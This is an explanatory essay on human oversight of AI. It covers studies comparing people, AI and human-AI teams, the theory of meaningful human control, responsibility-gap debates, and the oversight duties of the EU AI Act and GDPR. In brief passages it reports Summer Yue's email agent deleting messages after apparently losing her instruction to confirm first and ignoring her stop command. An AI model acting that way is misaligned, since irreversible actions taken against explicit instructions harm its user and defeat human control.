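A broader test compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that the JAMA article relied on, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. To compare tasks scored on different scales, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

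| Performance of people and AI together | Average g |
| --- | --- |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| Compared with people, on tasks where people beat AI | +0.46 |
| Compared with AI, on tasks where AI beat people | −0.54 |

So AI usually helped people, but the combination was usually worse than the better of the two alone. For someone deciding whether to add a reviewer to a system, the most relevant comparison is between the combination and the system alone. Adding a person made the results worse on average where AI was better than people. Where people were better, the gain over the AI alone was even larger than +0.46, because that figure measures the gain over people alone, who already outperformed the AI.

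One set of experiments in the collection shows both patterns. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time, and changed only the task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

People raised the AI's error rate on the hotel reviews from 27% to 31%, so by the formula they must have replaced at least 5.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. On the birds, they cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess.

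This result may not apply to oversight in general. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they test old systems. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice. That resembles approving each action, but is quite different from auditing a system's results or suspending it when they get worse. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

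The participants also had little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the human–AI combination tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = +0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). When they got explanations but no feedback, it did worse (g = −0.31). No study deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

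Newer AI has not changed the main pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the older studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second result comes from only 171 measurements, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

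AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from another company found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30. That is reassuring, although the team calls its checks small.

### Doctors and AI

Medical studies often seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI. But Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that clinicians working with AI did no better than medical AI alone. Both findings can be true, since a doctor with AI can do better than a doctor without it and still do no better than the AI alone.

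*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that in Liu and colleagues' review of 52 studies, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other in sequence. This matters for oversight because in many review procedures the machine finishes its work before the person starts.

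*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation, found no significant difference in accuracy between physicians with AI help and the AI alone. The study was too small to show which did better, since its results are compatible with the physicians having less than half the AI's odds of being right or more than three times those odds.

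The result was clearer for writing. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals rated medical validity at 4 or higher for an estimated 85% of physician-revised AI drafts, 65% of texts written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, but its result is plausible because an editor who can improve part of a draft has more ways to help than a reviewer who can only accept or reject a diagnosis.

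People can also help when their mistakes differ from the machine's. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses in a study of written cases, because people and AIs could often make up for each other's failures. If people and machines find the same cases hard, a reviewer can do little to correct the machine's mistakes.

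This suggests sending only some cases to people. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* recounts a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard. In his team's randomized study of 227 radiologists, an AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar thinks the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. He proposes letting the AI read the scans on which its confidence is high and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they are unsure.

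The two systems in the table above show why this could work. If they were one system, wrong on 10% of its hard cases and 2% of its easy ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall error rate would be 6%. Having the same reviewer check everything would lower this only to 5.8%, but having them check just the hard cases would lower it to 4.9%. However, the system has to identify the hard cases itself, and no reviewer will see its errors in the cases it classifies as easy.

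### Measuring errors when the right answer is hidden

All these comparisons require knowing the right answer, but in many real decisions nobody learns what it was. For example, a judge who requires bail never learns how the defendant would have behaved without it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for comparing decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together. The researchers tested it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money, known as cash bail, to be released. An algorithm uses the person's age and criminal history to recommend for or against cash bail. The researchers chose at random which cases the judge would see with the recommendation.

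Because the choice was random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, the judge correctly releases 60 with the recommendation and 57 without it. Nobody knows how many of the others would have stayed out of trouble. But since the total who would have done so is the same in both groups, the judge must have required unnecessary bail from three more people without the recommendation. The researchers can also observe how many of those released without bail got into trouble. They can therefore calculate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, even though they don't know either rate.

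The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so its performance is harder to assess. The uncertain cases, about 9% of those without a recommendation, are the ones where the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have. The researchers assume the best and then the worst about these cases to get a range for how the algorithm alone would compare.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied 1,891 bail decisions and found that seeing an algorithm's recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in about 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it. Replacing the judge with either the algorithm or Llama 3, an older language model given the algorithm's inputs and a written instruction, would have led to more unnecessary bail. The Llama 3 result doesn't show how a current model would do, but the study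 is an example of a person improving on the system in use.

The researchers also varied how much weight they gave each kind of error. For violent crime, they could conclude that the judge was better than the algorithm if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who went on to commit such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. Below these thresholds, they could not tell which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight they tried. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

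### What average accuracy leaves out

A reviewer can also change who benefits from a system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 job openings at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a CV database and contact suitable people. Since 2023 they have also been able to see a list of candidates recommended by AI. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1.0 means equal rates.

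The ratio was 0.81 when recruiters searched by themselves and 0.85 when they looked at the AI's list and then searched for more people. It would have been 0.70 if they had just contacted the AI's top candidates. The improvement over recruiters alone is modest and may not be due to the AI, since recruiters chose which jobs to use it for. (The paper reports a gap of 0.063, but its averages differ by 0.041.) The improvement over the AI alone is larger. More equal lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, but the study cannot show whether they led to better hires.

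It is also debatable whether 1.0 is the right target. The main comparison covers everyone with a CV online, not just people qualified for a given job. Among candidates for executive and board positions, where men hold three-quarters of the CVs, the ratio was 1.39, so women were more likely than men to be contacted. Some people would call that a fair correction and others a new bias. More data on accuracy won't settle that disagreement, or how many unnecessary bail orders are worth one prevented crime. Someone has to make these choices, which is an argument for human judgment, but not necessarily in every case, because a court or company could choose its priorities once and review them later.

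Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who makes average results worse may still be worth keeping if that person prevents a few extremely damaging errors. The weighted calculation above can justify this, but it requires the person's catch rate for such disasters, which an ordinary experiment is too small to measure. If a disaster happens once in 100,000 decisions, researchers would need about 300,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A person might catch such an error easily because it is absurd, like a dose a hundred times too large, or miss it because it looks normal, like a false match between lookalikes. People can also cause disasters by overriding the system. Anyone who defends a reviewer as a guard against catastrophe should therefore show that the reviewer catches that kind of error.

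Finally, people may want a hearing, meaning a chance to put their case to someone who can change the decision. Hearings are valuable partly because they can make decisions more accurate. A loan applicant can explain that she missed three payments because she was in hospital, which was not in the data the lender's system had. In the formula, this raises the catch rate. But many people would say that a defendant or a rejected applicant is owed a hearing even if it makes decisions no more accurate, because they have to live with the result and deserve an answer to their objections.

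A techno-optimist can accept this and still oppose routine review. A right to be heard requires someone with the time to listen and the authority to change the outcome. A lender could offer such a hearing only to applicants who ask for one. The right doesn't justify having a clerk approve every decision without speaking to the applicant.

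## What makes human control meaningful

A clerk who approves every loan decision without speaking to an applicant is in the loop. No money goes out until she clicks, but most people would hesitate to say that she controls the lending. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explained why in their 2018 theory, and much of the later work on meaningful human control builds on that theory or disputes it.

### Why presence and causal influence fall short

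The clerk can block a loan, but she cannot correct the income data or change how the software scores it, and those powers may matter more to the applicant.

Giving a person more power over a machine would not be enough by itself to make her control meaningful, because she may lack the time, attention or knowledge to use that power well. For example, the driver of a car that steers itself may have working brakes but not know that the car can mistake a white truck for sky.

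Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn to the philosophy of free will to explain what is missing. Philosophers have long debated how much control a person needs to be responsible for an action. Some think responsibility requires a special human power to escape ordinary causes. If so, handing a decision to a machine might by itself end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they have the right kind of control.

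John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two compatibilists, call that kind "guidance control". It has two conditions:

- **The process that leads to the action responds to reasons.** Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that she ought to go out, and be unable to. Her reasons have no effect on what she does, so she lacks control.
- **The process is the person's own.** She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she chose to rely on chance, and she cannot blame the coin. Someone acting under brainwashing has no such ownership.

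Fischer and Ravizza wrote about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expand the process through which people act to include the machine, its operators, its designers and the rules they follow. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

### Tracking: what would happen if things were otherwise

A system tracks a reason or a fact if its behaviour would change when that reason or fact changed. The idea comes from Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge.

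Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is beating Nadal, and you go to make coffee. It starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see Federer serving for the match in the recording, and turn off the television, sure that he is the champion. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

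Nozick argues that you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a military system that checks whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were present and none when they were absent, so a single correct report is little evidence of tracking.

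A system can do well on an ordinary accuracy test and still fail this one. For example, a program was trained to tell wolves from huskies in photos. Most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the program learned to look for snow. It correctly classified new photos that followed the same pattern, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. Testing it on more photos of the same kind would never expose the fault. A tester has to change the background while keeping the animal the same, and then do the reverse.

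A system must also track what people want done about the facts. Summer Yue's email agent seems to have failed to do this. She believes it lost her instruction to confirm before acting. If so, after that it would have deleted the same messages even if she had never given the instruction.

No system will respond perfectly, so someone has to decide how well it must respond for its purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a care robot to notice a person's distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. Designers can also make the task easier by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet the condition in a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

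### Tracing: who understood, and knew they would answer for it

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too impaired at that moment to control anything. We still hold her responsible, because we trace her responsibility back to her choice to drink knowing that she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, we would trace responsibility back to that person instead.

Responsibility for what a machine does can often be traced to several people. Airliners carry a system that steers them away from a collision, and pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the cockpit will let him do what he may have to do. If he skips the check and is then locked into a collision course, he may be responsible even though he could do nothing by then.

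Pilots can't inspect everything themselves, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people fails, responsibility may trace to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make the pilot's own check reasonably easy.

The resulting condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for it. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. The result is a responsibility gap in which nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake, even though everyone means well and the necessary knowledge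 exists.

Naming someone in an official procedure cannot by itself close such a gap. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would need to judge before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off at once, and how well its operators were trained. A commander who approves the weapon's use without being able to judge these things risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed without having had real control.

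### Whose reasons count, and what if they are bad?

The theory requires a system to track human reasons, but these need not be its operator's. They may be those of designers, regulators or the public. A self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit even when its passenger is late tracks the reasons of the legislators who set the limit, rather than the passenger's.

It also follows that a system can do terrible things while under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because that suits her. The weapon does what she wants, she understands it, and she is plainly to blame. They conclude that both conditions are met, and that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

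This example shows that the standard depends on what "relevant" means. If the relevant reasons are whatever moves the person in charge, almost any obedient machine meets the standard. If they are the reasons that really count for or against an act, the commander's weapon should fail, because the civilians' lives had no effect on what it did. Some later work on the theory takes this second reading, which is more demanding but requires people to agree on which reasons count before they can say whether a system is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will sometimes disagree about this.

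### The two conditions applied to a benefits system

To use the theory, a designer has to name particular facts and people. For example, an agency might pay a benefit in any month when a person earns less than $800. Its software might take each person's yearly earnings from the tax office and divide them by twelve.

A claimant earns $2,000 a month from January to June, then loses her job and earns nothing for the rest of the year. She should receive the benefit from July to December. The software averages her yearly income of $12,000 to $1,000 a month and refuses her every time. Using the yearly average gives the right answer for everyone with steady earnings, so the software's overall accuracy may look excellent even though it doesn't check what people earned each month.

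| What the agency must ensure | How to check | Evidence of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments follow monthly earnings | Move the same yearly earnings into different months | The payments do not change |
| Payments ignore irrelevant facts | Change only the claimant's name | The payments change |
| Payments follow the law | Raise the limit to $900 in a test copy | Someone who earns $850 still gets nothing |
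| An accepted correction takes effect | Have a caseworker record that an employer reported the wrong wage | The refusal stands |
| A named official understands the system | Ask the official to predict its decisions in unusual cases | The predictions are wrong, or the official refers every question to the supplier |
| That official accepts responsibility | Ask the official and the supplier separately who answers for a wrongful refusal | Each names the other |

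The first four checks concern tracking and the last two concern tracing. None of them requires anyone to approve individual payments. Their main weakness is that testers can only vary the facts they think of. For example, someone had to suspect that snow mattered before testing for it. This limit is a good reason to ask claimants and caseworkers what goes wrong.

The checks also don't test whether the agency's aims are fair. If a government deliberately refuses help to people who need it, software that carries out this policy could pass every check, although it would at least be clear who was responsible.

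### Turning the theory into design requirements

A group at Delft University of Technology that included van den Hoven derived four more practical properties from the two conditions. In the version by Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, these are:

1. **An explicit moral domain.** Designers state the morally significant situations in which the system should operate, as well as those it can technically handle. The benefits agency might let its software recalculate payments but not accuse anyone of fraud.
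2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the machine need pictures of the task that fit together. Trouble follows if the software counts everyone at one address as a household while officials mean people who share their money.
3. **Responsibility that matches power.** A person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** Someone must be able to connect what the machine does with the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

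The third property is the most useful addition. A junior engineer might fully understand a system's faults and expect to be blamed for them, yet have no authority to delay its release. The tracing condition, read literally, could count her as the responsible person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly don't intend this, since they want someone who can take active steps to prevent harm, but it is better to state that requirement explicitly.

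Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the properties with an invented hiring system that scores video interviews by candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its designers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer appears to have control because it sets the pass mark, but it gets no explanation of the scores. The system may give high scores for whatever the well-reviewed employees have in common, such as an accent, whether or not it helps them do the job. The employer could not tell if this were happening, and moving the pass mark would change how many candidates pass without fixing it.

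Santoni de Sio helped develop another refinement, which ranks reasons by how closely they govern what a machine does. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes this "proximity scale" as a key step in applying the theory to cars. A driver's wish to brake now is a near reason, her plan to get home safely is more distant, and the values behind society's traffic rules are more distant still.

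The scale helps explain what went wrong in the 2016 crash with the white truck. The car responded to the driver's decision to let it take over. It could not respond to his wish to arrive alive, because it detected neither the truck nor that he was not ready to step in. A car that detected an inattentive driver and pulled over would be more automated and also under better human control, so techno-optimists and defenders of control could both want it.

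It is harder to know what to do when relevant reasons conflict. Kozlovski, also at Delft, argues that the theory has said too little about what happens when people weigh reasons against each other. The benefits agency has good reason both to pay a hungry family today and to verify the claim first. There may be no single correct balance for the software to track. If so, someone has to choose one, and the tracing condition at least requires the agency to make sure that this person knows they made a choice.

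Calvert also describes a method for scoring how well an automated driving system meets the tracing condition, based on how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. A score would help engineers compare designs. But adding up several people's partial understanding could hide the problem seen with the programmers and the commanders, where no single person understands enough.

### Is the responsibility gap a real problem?

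The best-known reason for wanting meaningful human control is the worry about responsibility gaps. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) surveys the standard examples, including military drones and self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against any use of autonomous weapons because of this problem.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that such gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but no human can be blamed for it. Their argument then runs as follows:

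1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.
4. A gap would need blame to be both fitting and impossible, which is a contradiction.

The argument works against that definition. But the term can also have a more modest meaning, a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for because nobody had enough control or knowledge. This definition does not assume that blame is fitting, so it is not contradictory.

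Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also answer the modest version. They argue that some harms are accidents, and that it isn't a problem if nobody is to blame for them. In other cases, people stop looking for someone to blame too soon. The operator may have a good excuse, but an engineer who skipped a safety test can still be indirectly to blame, much like someone who sabotages another person's brakes. They also reject the argument that blame must be fitting when a machine causes harm because it would be fitting if a human had done the same thing. In their view, machines that cannot grasp moral reasons are more like young children, whom we don't blame either.

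They say we should worry about a "control gap", which exists when an agent has less control than it morally ought to have or, if it cannot understand moral reasons, less than it ought to imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap from the moment she starts the car, even if she gets home without hitting anyone, because she exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun dazzles her does not have one, however terrible the result.

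This is a better reason to want control than having someone to blame. It applies before anyone is hurt, when there is still time to fix the machine. It also allows different standards for machines and people, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the acceptable risk may be lower for machines.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap, and meaningful human control is only one of them. The others are to give the agent real moral agency (which today's machines lack), to add safety barriers such as hard limits, and to restrict where and how it may operate. A techno-optimist could therefore argue that barriers and restrictions sometimes make a person's intervention unnecessary. That seems right, but somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable and keep the barriers working. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give this duty to designers, manufacturers and regulators, so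 people who understand the system and accept responsibility for it are still needed, but at an earlier stage.

Philosophers disagree about how to understand responsibility gaps. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. The advice for the benefits agency hardly depends on who is right. The agency should find out before launch whether anyone understands the software well enough to prevent a wrongful refusal.

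### Objections from the debate about weapons

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that operators can keep their moral agency inside fast systems. If a machine proposes targets faster than a person can think about them, the person has to adapt to its pace and ends up processing targets rather than deliberating about them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree. They cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers can feel less responsible for the resulting decisions, and they say that a commander who doesn't feel that an action is hers may fail the tracing condition regardless of the rules.

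One reply is to have people make the decision earlier, when they have time to think. Wood (2026) defends a strong version of this, arguing that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when civilians are unlikely to be using heavy machinery, and limit how long it operates. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. These limits narrow what the weapon can do, and its users remain responsible for choosing them.

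Wood objects that the tracking condition sets too high a standard for machines. A thermostat cannot detect that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and must not get cold. If its owner forgets to turn up the heat, Wood says, the owner has neglected a duty, but the thermostat was still under control. Similarly, a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence.

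The thermostat example is weaker than it looks, because the condition applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines. The thermostat need not understand illness if its owner can learn about the colleague and change the setting. Wood adds that the owner might be able to change it only early in the morning. If he hears about the visit at noon, it is too late for him to change the temperature. Wood would still call this control, since the owner chose the setting and accepted the limitation. On the tracking view it is not control, because the arrangement has stopped responding to a reason that matters.

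The same disagreement arises if a school bus drives into the target area after launch. Wood's limits on time and place, which resemble the separate lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for self-driving cars, make this less likely but not impossible. The difference matters more when the surroundings can change quickly, so Wood's case is far stronger for an hour in an empty desert than for a week near a town. Wood also explicitly assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapons well, and he excludes systems that keep learning after launch.

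Wood's most useful point concerns software that recommends targets to people who then approve them. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will, by carrying out what that person has decided, from systems onto which people offload their will. An officer who plans an attack in detail and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has made the important decisions, while one who approves a list of targets because the software is probably right may have made none, despite approving every strike. This distinction supports Schwarz's worry about operators but gives reason to reject the usual remedy of adding an approval step. Experiments are needed to establish how often people defer in this way, and Wood allows that better design and training can make it less common.

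### Could a fully automatic system meet both conditions?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that even highly autonomous weapons might remain under meaningful human control after further technical and institutional progress, if people used them only in suitable operations. Civilian cases are easier. A corrected version of the benefits software could raise a person's payment automatically in the month their earnings fell. If the software passed the checks above, and an official who understood it had the authority to change it, nobody would need to see the individual payments.

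This resolves much of the disagreement with techno-optimists, whose best arguments are against having a person review every decision. An AI that diagnoses patients without a doctor's approval could also be under meaningful human control if it responded to the facts and wishes that should affect each patient's care, and if someone competent accepted responsibility for using it.

Techno-optimists would have to give up the idea that good average results are enough. On this theory, a system that performs efficiently without responding to the right reasons is not under meaningful control. They can fairly ask why that should matter if fewer people get hurt. The best answer is that an average describes the conditions the system has met so far. Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones despite their low crash rate, though the closed lanes should have changed where they went.

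The conditions are much harder to meet for a general-purpose agent. A benefits agency can list most of the facts that should affect a payment, but nobody can write such a list for an assistant that shops, books travel and answers email, because the relevant reasons depend on what its owner cares about that day. The owner may not think of some of them until the agent is about to act. Before a step that is hard to undo, such as deleting an inbox, asking the owner may be the agent's only practical way to learn those reasons.

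## What the law requires of human oversight

Most laws on human oversight chiefly concern whether a person can stop the system and whether a person took part in a particular decision. A designer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Few laws require a system to track the right reasons or an official to understand the system, both of which are harder to check.

### The EU AI Act: someone must be able to step in

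The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Shopping agents are not on the Act's list. A person who uses one for private errands is also not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

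Article 14 puts the main duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

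1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Summer Yue's email agent was not a high-risk system, but her failed stop command shows why the last item matters.

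None of the five abilities requires a person to approve each output. A bank could let software decide on loans and still comply with Article 14, if competent staff watched the results and could step in.

The Act does require approval for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This is a large exception because a false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

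The face-recognition study described earlier gives a rough idea of what the second person adds. At the strictest setting, its volunteers caught 79% of false matches and accepted 67% of true ones. If two volunteers judged independently and both had to agree, they would stop about 96% of the false matches but confirm only 45% of the true ones. A close lookalike will often fool both people, so the gain is probably smaller. Trained staff should also reject fewer true matches than the volunteers did.

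The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think normal use presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The July 2026 amendment to the Act left the requirements for overseers unchanged, as the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

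Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A hospital could therefore appoint one well-qualified radiologist to oversee a tool that reads thousands of scans a day. A regulator might object that this isn't effective oversight, but would have no numerical limit to cite. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) similarly criticises the Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last.

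These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for the listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the amendment delaying them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier.

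### Being aware of automation bias

The most unusual of the five duties concerns automation bias, the only cognitive bias that Article 14 names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but the wording does not require overseers to rely on the system less. A provider could read it as requiring only a warning in the manual.

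Workload, tiredness, training and screen design can all affect automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer decides how many cases an overseer gets in an hour. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, doesn't mention the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to provide training and support should cover it. Their reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

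Enforcement would also be hard. One wrong approval is weak evidence of inattention, because an attentive person might have made the same mistake. An investigator would need a long series of decisions, or an expert who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps.

People often disagree about the right answer, too. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which ten women and ten men apply for a job and the software picks three women and four men for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the list breaks the promise, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the software, or may have sensibly decided that a difference of one person is not meaningful.

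Laux and Ruschemeier want a stricter reading of the law. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers and deployers should have to take measures that reduce automation bias, and the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research. They also see a risk that a provider that fears a fine for automation bias could design its system to make overseers doubt it too much. This would raise the rate of wrongful overrides, harming the deployer and the people affected.

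Some systems are exempt from these duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. If staff defer to the system anyway, Article 14 does not apply to it, even though it has more influence than the provider declared.

### The GDPR: decisions without a person

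Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may fully automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

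The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

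The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's formal decision counted. The lender couldn't explain the score, and the rules on automated decisions wouldn't have required the agency to explain it to the applicant, though it could.

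After the ruling, a company that designs a score for others to use can no longer rely on a customer's employee making the final decision, because the company's own duties can depend on how much weight that employee gives the score. The company may not know how much weight the score gets unless it asks its customers how often they depart from its recommendations.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still make solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Baum and Laux explain this with their distinction between a gate and a switch. Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a gate, meaning a person who considers each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch, meaning someone outside the process who can correct it. A lender with an excellent safety officer but no loan clerks could satisfy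 Article 14 and still need one of the exceptions to Article 22. A lender whose clerks carefully consider each application, but whose managers never check whether the software is getting worse, could satisfy Article 22 and still violate Article 14.

Breaches can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. But Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision, so many token reviews probably go unnoticed.

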